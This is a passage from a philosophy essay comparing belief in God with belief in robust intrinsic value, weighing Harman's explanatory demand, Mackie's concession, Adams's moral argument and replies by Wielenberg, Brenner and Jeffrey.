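If believers in value can exempt themselves from the explanatory demand like this, it is hard to see who couldn't do the same. An astrologer might say that only astrological arguments bear on whether Mars makes people aggressive, and that astronomers misunderstand what kind of claim she is making. Dworkin's answer was that astrologers make causal claims. If we define astrology broadly enough, the claim that planets don't influence our characters is itself an astrological claim, and a true one.

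Scanlon answers in a similar way. He thinks the standards of a domain settle what exists in it only if its claims don't conflict with those of other domains. People who believe in witches think that witches make crops fail and children fall ill. These are claims about the physical world, so believers can't ignore what scientists find about crops and illness. But Scanlon thinks that purely normative claims never conflict with science. The claim that the driver has a reason to turn the wheel doesn't predict that he will turn it, nor does it predict anything else.

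This is a good answer to the astrologer, and to anyone who thinks that God cures the sick when strangers pray for them. But it doesn't answer a theist who thinks that God approves of kindness without ever interfering or leaving a trace, and that theology has its own standards for finding out what God approves of. Her claims don't conflict with anything in science. Scanlon could object that her claims imply that a person of some kind exists, but the theist could reply that whether God exists is a question for theologians.

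We can also invent practices that conflict with nothing. Enoch and Tristram McPherson raise this difficulty with the example of *counter-reasons*. In their imagined community, people treat the fact that an action will hurt somebody as a counter-reason to do it, and have consistent rules for weighing counter-reasons against one another. Scanlon can accept that there are truths about counter-reasons and say that we have no reason to act on them. Its members can answer that they have no counter-reason to act on our reasons. Scanlon thinks this answer is irrelevant because the question of what to do is a question about reasons. A robust realist will want a further fact that makes us right and them wrong, which Scanlon doesn't offer.

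### Theologians who deny that God is an entity

Some theologians have also tried to keep their claims about God without positing that such a being exists. The Anglican priest Don Cupitt argued in *Taking Leave of God* (1980) that God is a symbol of the religious life and its demands rather than a being who exists independently of us. The German-American theologian Paul Tillich wrote that "to argue that God exists is to deny him," because he thought that God is "being-itself" and so can't be one of the things that exist.

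In *Theological Anti-Realism*, Keller (2014) sets three conditions for being a realist about a subject. The truths about it must not depend on what we think or want, our sentences about it must work as sentences do elsewhere, and people who make claims about it must aim at the truth. Keller imagines a theologian who says that "God exists" just means that human beings are fundamentally good. Even if it is objectively true that they are, she isn't a realist about God, because she has changed what the sentence means.

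Keller's second condition is also a problem for Parfit, who uses "there are" in a special sense when he talks about reasons. Parfit eventually accepted something like this, and in the last volume of *On What Matters* (2017) he called his view "Non-Realist Cognitivism".

Keller reports that many theologians regard realism as a form of idolatry, because they think saying God exists treats God as an object in the world. But we can say that Adam and the number two both exist without supposing they are at all alike. Keller also points out that "believing in" something has two meanings. According to the New Testament, even demons believe that God exists, but they are not on God's side. A person can also believe in honest politicians, in the sense of being in favour of them, while thinking there aren't any. People can believe in kindness in this second sense whether or not it has intrinsic value.

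An atheist would find little to disagree with in Cupitt's view, but most religious people would say that he has given up what they believe. Scanlon and Parfit give up less, because they still think that cruelty would be wrong even if nobody thought so, whereas Cupitt doesn't think that God would exist if there were no people. A theologian with a view like theirs would have to say that God loves us, whatever anyone thinks, but that God doesn't have to exist for this to be true. That is very hard to understand, because love requires someone who loves. "Agony is bad" requires agony, but it isn't obvious that it requires anything else. This is an advantage for belief in value, although robust realists can't use it if they insist that the badness is a further fact.

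### Tropman's case and Tilley's reply

In *Making Sense of Explanatory Objections to Moral Realism* (2013), Elizabeth Tropman considers several reasons for requiring moral facts to explain things, and finds that none raises a compelling difficulty for realism in particular. She then offers her own account of why explanation matters, on which realists may be able to defend themselves. Tilley (2020), in *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, distinguishes three versions of the demand that Tropman discusses: unless a moral fact explains something, we can't know it, it isn't a genuine fact, or it isn't objective.

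Tilley replies only to what Tropman says about the first version, which is closest to Harman's argument. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alice makes a great sacrifice to keep her word, and Charles believes that what she did was just. Harman would ask whether the justice of her action helps to explain Charles's belief. Tropman objects that the explanation could give us knowledge of justice only if Charles's belief was already credible. But the demand is supposed to settle whether such beliefs are credible, so she concludes that it is inappropriate.

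Tilley answers that we are trying to explain why Charles *has* the belief, and that his having it is a fact about his psychology whether or not the belief is credible. Suppose a man becomes convinced, for no good reason, that someone has been in his flat. His conviction may be worthless as testimony, but if the best explanation of it were that he had half-consciously noticed a burglar's footprints, we would have some reason to believe there had been a burglar. Tilley adds that Tropman's objection would apply equally to astronomy. An astronomer believes that there are billions of galaxies, and it is reasonable to ask whether the galaxies help to explain that belief.

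Many philosophers also treat the demand as a minimum, so a moral fact that explains nothing fails it, but one that explains something may still need further support. Tilley points out that Tropman's argument doesn't count against this version, because this version doesn't imply that an explanation is enough to make a belief credible.

Tilley seems to be right that realists can't dismiss the demand as confused. They have to show either that moral facts explain something or that we can know them in some other way, as Enoch and Shafer-Landau (2007), in *Moral and theological realism*, both hold. Schechter suggests one such way. Stated carefully, the demand is that a kind of fact be either part of our evidence or part of the best explanation of it. We believe what is in our evidence without needing it to explain anything else, and perhaps some simple moral truths are in our evidence, along with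 simple truths of logic and mathematics.

Schechter calls this a promising approach for robust realists, but it depends on what we count as evidence. Harman counted only what we observe, and had no argument for excluding everything else. If the realist also counts "agony is bad, whatever anyone wants", the sceptic will say she has assumed what she needed to show. Plantinga could also count "God made all this" as part of the woman's evidence when she looks at the night sky, and an atheist who objects will need a reason that doesn't also apply to the claim about agony.

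## Intrinsic value and God compared directly

An atheist who believes in intrinsic value may want to apply the explanatory demand to God but not to value. She can do this consistently only if some difference between the two makes the demand fair for God but not for value. Shafer-Landau noticed in 2007 that sceptical arguments against moral realism and against theism are strikingly alike, and that philosophers had hardly explored the parallels. He sketched four arguments that seem to work against both beliefs, then concentrated on Harman's explanatory argument.

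Shafer-Landau thinks this argument threatens theism but not moral realism. One of his reasons is that a moral realist can accept Harman's demand and meet it by becoming a naturalist, as Sturgeon and Railton did. A theist who copied them would have to say facts about God are natural facts. In a passage that Jeffrey quotes in *Varieties of Theism and Moral Explanation* (2021), Shafer-Landau says this "just doesn't make sense" given Western conceptions of God, because monotheists have always taken God to be supernatural.

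This reason doesn't help robust realists. If they became naturalists to satisfy Harman, they would give up their view, just as the theist would. Robust realists can still say, as Shafer-Landau and Enoch do, that we can know some moral facts even if those facts explain nothing, but it seems theists can say the same about God.

Jeffrey adds that some theists think of God as part of nature, or of nature as part of God. If God is the whole universe, as some pantheists believe, then God has many observable effects. This correction is fair, but it doesn't help the theist much, because an atheist already believes in the universe and can accept this God as easily as Fyfe accepted Railton's account of what is good for Lonnie.

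Baras (2017), in *The Explanatory Challenge*, argues that Shafer-Landau's defence is implausible as it stands, and that once we repair it, theists can use it too. He thinks theists can also use Enoch's argument from deliberation, to the extent that it is plausible. Brenner, in *Theism and Explanationist Defenses of Moral Realism*, reports that Baras sees little prospect of moral facts explaining anything non-moral. Baras advises both realists and theists to reject or qualify the assumption that their beliefs must explain something to be justified.

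If Baras is right, an atheist can't use Harman's argument against belief in God but not against belief in intrinsic value. But two beliefs can survive the same objection without being equally well supported, so we still have to look at how God and value differ.

### God is supposed to act

Most theists believe that God creates things, answers prayers and speaks to prophets, whereas robust realists don't think the badness of pain causes anything. This is probably the main reason it seems natural to ask for traces of God and odd to ask for traces of value. Similarly, we might look for overturned bins if a neighbour said there was a fox in the garden, but we wouldn't look for physical traces if she said that 14 isn't a prime number.

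The difference shows that we can fairly test the belief that God has certain effects by looking for them. It doesn't show that belief in value has passed any test. The neighbour's claim about the fox wouldn't be more credible if she added that it never leaves a trace. If a belief needed no evidence whenever its object had no effects, a theist could make her belief easier to justify by believing in a God who does less.

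A theist who thinks that God exists necessarily can agree that God acts. She may say that his most important act is to bring the world into existence, so the world itself is the trace of his action. Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, mentions the usual objection that it isn't clear why God's existence should need less explanation than the universe's. She will answer that the universe might not have existed, whereas God had to.

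### Truths about value are necessary

If it is wrong to torture someone for fun, it seems to be wrong in every possible situation. An atheist might conclude that truths about value are like truths of arithmetic. They would hold whatever we observed, so we wouldn't need observations to support them. Whether God exists, by contrast, would be an ordinary question about what the world happens to contain.

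Theists who think that God exists necessarily will reject that last step. Baras doubts their view because we can easily conceive of a world without God, since "there would likely be many fewer atheists" if this were hard to do. What we can conceive is at least some guide to what is possible, so God's existence is probably not necessary.

But this reason applies equally to necessary truths about value. Harman's nihilist believes that nothing is good or bad in itself, so he can conceive of a world where that is true. An atheist who is a robust realist has to say that the nihilist is confused, or that we can sometimes conceive of the impossible. A theist can give either reply to someone who claims to conceive of a world without God.

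Even a necessary truth can need an explanation. Baras's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (100, for instance, is 3 + 97). Suppose we had checked it only up to 100. We would suspect either that it fails for some larger number or that it holds for a reason. We wouldn't be satisfied if someone told us that it needs no reason because, if it is true, it has to be true.

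Calling a claim necessary doesn't make it more likely to be true either. "Agony is bad in itself" may be necessary if it is true, but then it is impossible if it is false, so this gives someone who is unsure about it no reason to be more confident.

### Theism predicts events

Suffering is an older and harder test of belief in God than any trial of prayer. If God is perfectly good and can do anything, we would not expect babies to be born with diseases that kill them painfully within a week. But however many babies die this way, their deaths don't conflict with the claim that their pain is bad.

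This is a real difference, and the atheist can use it even if she doesn't believe in value, because theists think that suffering is bad and that God cares about it, so their own beliefs lead them to expect less suffering. But the difference gives her no evidence for value, whereas theists can at least hope to find events that support their belief.

People have refuted many claims that would have been necessary if true, so a theist cannot rule out evidence against God's existence by replying that he exists necessarily. For example, a conjecture Leonhard Euler made in the eighteenth century implied that no fifth power is the sum of just four others, but in 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Similarly, if a perfectly good God exists necessarily, pointless suffering is impossible, so a single clear case of it would show that there is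 no such God.

Her better reply is that no case is clear, because God may have reasons for allowing suffering that we can't understand. This protects her belief from the evidence of suffering, but it also weakens the evidence in its favour. If we can't tell what God would prevent, it is hard to be confident about what he would create, so an orderly world full of living things is weaker evidence that he made it.

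### A property may cost less than a being

Another proposed difference is that God would be an additional person, with a mind and unlimited power, while badness is only a feature of pain, which we already believe in. Similarly, believing that a man's cat is bad-tempered requires us to accept less than believing that he has a second, invisible cat.

This is a good point about value as naturalists understand it, but not as robust realists do. A bad temper is a familiar kind of feature, but intrinsic value, as Moore admitted, would not be. The robust realist therefore adds a new kind of property, while the theist adds a very unusual example of a familiar kind of thing, a person without a body. It isn't obvious which of them asks us to accept more.

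The comparison changes if the theist is also a robust realist, as she may well be if she believes that God is perfectly good. She then believes in everything the atheist realist believes in, and in God as well. For someone already convinced that there are robust values, God is an unnecessary assumption unless God explains something she would otherwise have to leave unexplained.

Saying that God exists necessarily doesn't remove the theist's need to justify adding God to her beliefs. Otherwise, we could add a unicorn to ours without justification by saying that it exists necessarily. The theist could instead repeat that God isn't one more thing in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an atheist who thinks the basic things in nature exist on their own is also making a risky claim. This is a good reply to that atheist, but not to Flew's negative atheist, who makes no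 such claim.

### Mackie on strange entities

Fyfe's ally J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. An objectively good end would somehow have to contain a demand that we pursue it, whatever we happened to want. We would also need a special ability to detect such demands, quite unlike our ordinary ways of finding things out.

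Mackie was also puzzled by supervenience. Causing pain just for fun, for example, is wrong because it is cruel. He thought the connection between the cruelty and the wrongness isn't a matter of logic or of what the words mean, but that the two don't merely happen to occur together either. He asks "just what in the world is signified by this 'because'?" (quoted in Wielenberg 2009, *In Defense of Non-Natural, Non-Theistic Moral Realism*).

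Strangeness alone is not a good reason to deny that something exists. Trillions of neutrinos pass through each of us unnoticed every second. That would have sounded absurd two centuries ago, but physicists have since detected neutrinos. Mackie's argument works best as a reason to require strong grounds for believing in objective values, and realists who have such grounds could accept that values are strange.

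Mackie was an atheist, but in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982) he conceded that objective values would make God more probable. He argued that it would be so peculiar for values to be attached to natural facts that this would be most unlikely to happen in the ordinary course of events, and that a god with the power to attach them would be a reasonable explanation. The concession was a small problem for Mackie because he didn't believe in objective values, but it is a bigger one for an atheist who does.

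Suppose someone agrees with Mackie about this, and thinks the probability that God exists is 0.5 if there are objective values and 0.05 if there are none. If she is 80% sure that there are objective values, her probability that God exists should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. If she were only 10% sure, it should be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095.

The connection works in the other direction too. Suppose she is 80% sure of objective values and then becomes certain that there is no God. Her earlier probability that there are objective values but no God was 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and her earlier probability that there is no God was 1 − 0.41 = 0.59. Her new probability for objective values should be 0.4 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.68. These figures are invented, but anyone who accepts Mackie's concession should become less sure of objective values when she stops believing in God. To avoid this, an atheist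 realist has to argue that objective values are just as likely without God.

### Arguing from value to God

Theists who agree with Mackie's concession but do believe in objective values can turn it into an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most arguments of this kind have the same form:

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. God is the best explanation of them.
3. So God probably exists.

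The encyclopedia points out that a theist can find non-believers who support each premise. Atheist realists accept the first, and Mackie and Friedrich Nietzsche accept something like the second. This is some evidence that neither premise assumes that God exists. But an atheist who finds the second premise convincing can reject the first, as Mackie did.

Robert Adams developed one of the most influential recent versions of the moral argument for God, which is about obligation. If I break a promise, I have reason to feel guilty and other people can properly blame me, whereas a mistake in logic may only make me feel silly. Adams thinks this is because obligations consist in what others require of us within relationships such as parenthood or citizenship. Not every such requirement is morally binding, because some social systems are evil. But if a good and loving God made us all, his requirements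 would have the right kind of authority over everyone. A theist can then argue that moral obligations are real and that God's commands explain them best.

*Atheist Morality Without God* (2025), an essay by an atheist, quotes an objection from the philosopher Louis Pojman, who asks what we add by saying that God commands an act if love or goodness already gives us a reason to do it. Adams can answer that the command makes the act something we *owe*. Paying for the roads might be a good idea even if nobody asked us to, but once there is a tax we can be at fault for not paying. However, a woman who lies to her sister seems to owe her an apology whether or not anyone else has forbidden lying. If the sister's own claim on her is enough to explain this, God's command isn't needed.

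Even if Adams is right about obligation, the argument doesn't show that intrinsic value depends on God. He limits his theory to obligations because of a difficulty from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If things were good only because God approved of them, God would have had no reason to approve of kindness instead of cruelty. Adams explains excellence separately, as a kind of resemblance to God. That account may fit wisdom or beauty, but it is harder to believe that agony is bad because it fails to resemble God.

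### Wielenberg's reply

Wielenberg, an atheist realist, rejects the second premise. He thinks some ethical facts, such as the fact that pain is bad in itself, are necessary and have no explanation. In his words, "they come from nowhere". Many theists say the same about God. Richard Swinburne, for example, calls God's existence "an ultimate brute fact".

The philosopher William Wainwright objected that a necessary truth needs an explanation unless it is trivial. "All bachelors are unmarried" is trivial, but "pain is bad in itself" isn't. Wielenberg replies that "God exists" isn't trivial either, so a theist who thinks that God's existence is necessary and unexplained can't accept Wainwright's rule.

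Wainwright therefore argued that God is a special case because nothing could have caused God to exist, whereas moral facts could have had causes, since we can make sense of the idea that God's commands cause them. Wielenberg answers that we can also make sense of a stone floating in space with nothing else existing, not even God. If whatever we can make sense of is possible, then God doesn't exist necessarily.

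Wainwright also suggested that God's existence is self-explanatory, so that anyone who fully grasped God's nature would see why he exists. He admitted this idea is "a bit opaque". Wielenberg thinks it is at least as mysterious as an unexplained ethical fact, and that we could still ask why God's nature has this feature.

This is a strong reply to theists who leave God unexplained. It does nothing to persuade a sceptic, and Wielenberg doesn't claim that it does. He doesn't argue that there are objective ethical facts, because the theists he is answering already agree that there are. Someone who believes in neither God nor intrinsic value can grant that Wielenberg is as entitled to leave value unexplained as theists are to leave God unexplained, and still ask for a reason to believe in either.

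Wielenberg also answers Mackie's question about "because". He says it stands for a necessary connection, so causing pain just for fun is wrong in every possible situation. But a necessary connection doesn't seem to be enough. The number 7 is prime in every possible situation in which someone does something cruel, but it isn't prime because someone was cruel. We still want to know how cruelty makes an act wrong.

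He is less confident about moral knowledge. Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* quotes him admitting that moral knowledge might seem to require much less luck if theism is true than if his own view is, since God could have designed us to get values right.

Baras argues that this answer doesn't help theists who think the facts about value are independent of God. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. If John and Judy have spent a year turning up at the same cafés, cinemas and museums, we won't believe it is a coincidence. Similarly, if our beliefs keep matching facts that have no effects on us, something should explain the match. These theists say God explains it. But if the facts are independent of God, then God's beliefs match them too, and that match is also unexplained. It doesn't help to say that God knows everything by definition, since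 we would still have to explain why there is a being who fits the definition.

A theist can avoid the problem by saying that values depend on God, but then she has to answer the *Euthyphro* difficulty. She could also say that God perceives values directly. Baras doesn't find this believable, but he concedes that it would work for anyone who does.

### Brenner on God's goodness

Almost all the philosophers who try to meet Harman's demand are naturalists. Brenner argues that theists can meet it too, and without giving up robust value. He compares two explanations of why there are creatures with bodies:

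1. God is perfectly good, so he wants to create good things. It would be good if there were embodied creatures, so he wanted to create them, and he did.
2. God wanted to create embodied creatures, and he did.

The second explanation is shorter, but it leaves God's desire unexplained. If God also created a beautiful universe, we have to add another unexplained desire, and so on for everything else he has done. In the first explanation, God's goodness accounts for all these desires. Harman complained that adding moral facts makes our explanations needlessly complicated. Brenner thinks that in God's case, our explanations are needlessly complicated without them.

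He contrasts this with Hitler. Suppose Hitler acted as he did partly because he lacked empathy. Some story about his life presumably explains why he lacked it, and once we know that story, we explain nothing more by calling him depraved. God had no upbringing, so there is no similar story about why he wants what he wants.

But traits other than goodness might also unify God's desires. We might say that God loves other beings and beauty. Fyfe could accept this description of God's psychology without thinking that anything is good in itself, just as we could explain Mother Teresa's prize by her charity instead of her goodness. Brenner could reply that God presumably also loves justice and truth, and that we then need to know what these things have in common. That would be a fair question, but a sceptic might answer that God just loves several things, as people do.

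Jeffrey objects that Brenner's argument assumes too much about God. Brenner assumes that God is a person whose desires form a single moral character, and that a perfectly good God must be *morally* good. Some theists deny that God is a person. Jeffrey adds that neither Harman nor the naturalists who answered him would let Brenner start by assuming that God exists.

Brenner is fairly open about these assumptions. He defines God as an immaterial person who is perfectly good, and he accepts that his reply will appeal only to people who already believe in such a God. So Jeffrey's objection doesn't refute him, but it does mean he has defended value only for theists who believe in that kind of God.

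Jeffrey thinks theists should argue from detailed conceptions of God, and gives forgiveness as an example. We usually think that a wrongdoer should apologise first, and that the victim can forgive him in a way that a bystander can't. A Christian might explain this by saying that the wrongdoer has damaged an order God created, in which he was meant to respect the victim, and that God's own forgiveness shows us how to repair it. It seems simpler to say that the victim can forgive him because she is the one he wronged. A detailed conception of God also has more in it that could be false. Jeffrey rightly replies that this is true of every detailed theory in ethics, but it means a detailed theory has to explain more than a vague one to be equally believable.

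An atheist could try to give value a similar role without God. Brenner mentions the philosopher John Leslie, who thinks the world exists because it is good that it should. If so, goodness explains why there is anything at all. But we have no idea how goodness could produce a world, and suffering counts against this theory as well as against a good creator.

### Consistent positions

A person can consistently accept both beliefs, reject both, or accept either one without the other.

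Someone who believes in both God and intrinsic value has to explain how they are related. Mark Murphy, whose argument Jeffrey sets out, thinks that a theist can't leave moral laws unexplained, as Wielenberg does. If we leave a cat in a room with a bowl of water and return days later to find the cat alive and the bowl empty, we can infer that the cat drank the water, because that is what cats do. Murphy thinks that it is similarly part of God's nature to be the source of everything else, so if God exists, he must explain the moral laws. Jeffrey answers that not all theists think of God this way. A loving God might leave people free to make some of the rules themselves. A theist who agrees with Murphy still has to answer the *Euthyphro* difficulty, and one who disagrees has to accept that something may exist independently of God. Both also have to answer the evidence of suffering.

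Someone who rejects both intrinsic value and God, like Mackie or Fyfe, avoids these problems. *Atheist Morality Without God* also takes this position, at least about value in the robust sense, and treats morality as a set of practices that help people live together. People who hold this position must defend a version of the explanatory demand that doesn't also rule out arithmetic or the rules of good reasoning, and must accept that some people may have no reason to help a stranger in agony.

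Naturalists can most easily accept value and reject God. A naturalist's values can help to explain what people do, so she can fairly hold God to the same explanatory standard. But her values may give Railton's knave no reason to change.

An atheist who believes in robust value can't reject God merely because we don't need him to explain anything, since she doesn't think we need value for that either. She can still cite suffering as evidence against God, but she also needs a positive reason to believe in value, of a kind she would accept from a theist. If her reason is that agony simply seems bad, for example, she also has to give some weight to Bonnet's experience of God.

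Few people believe in God and reject intrinsic value, but the position is consistent. Such a theist could agree with Fyfe that all value is a relation to desires and add that some of those desires are God's. She could not call God good in the sense of having value independent of everyone's desires, including his own. If God wanted people to be kind, a person would have a reason to be kind only if she wanted to please God or wanted something else that kindness would bring about.
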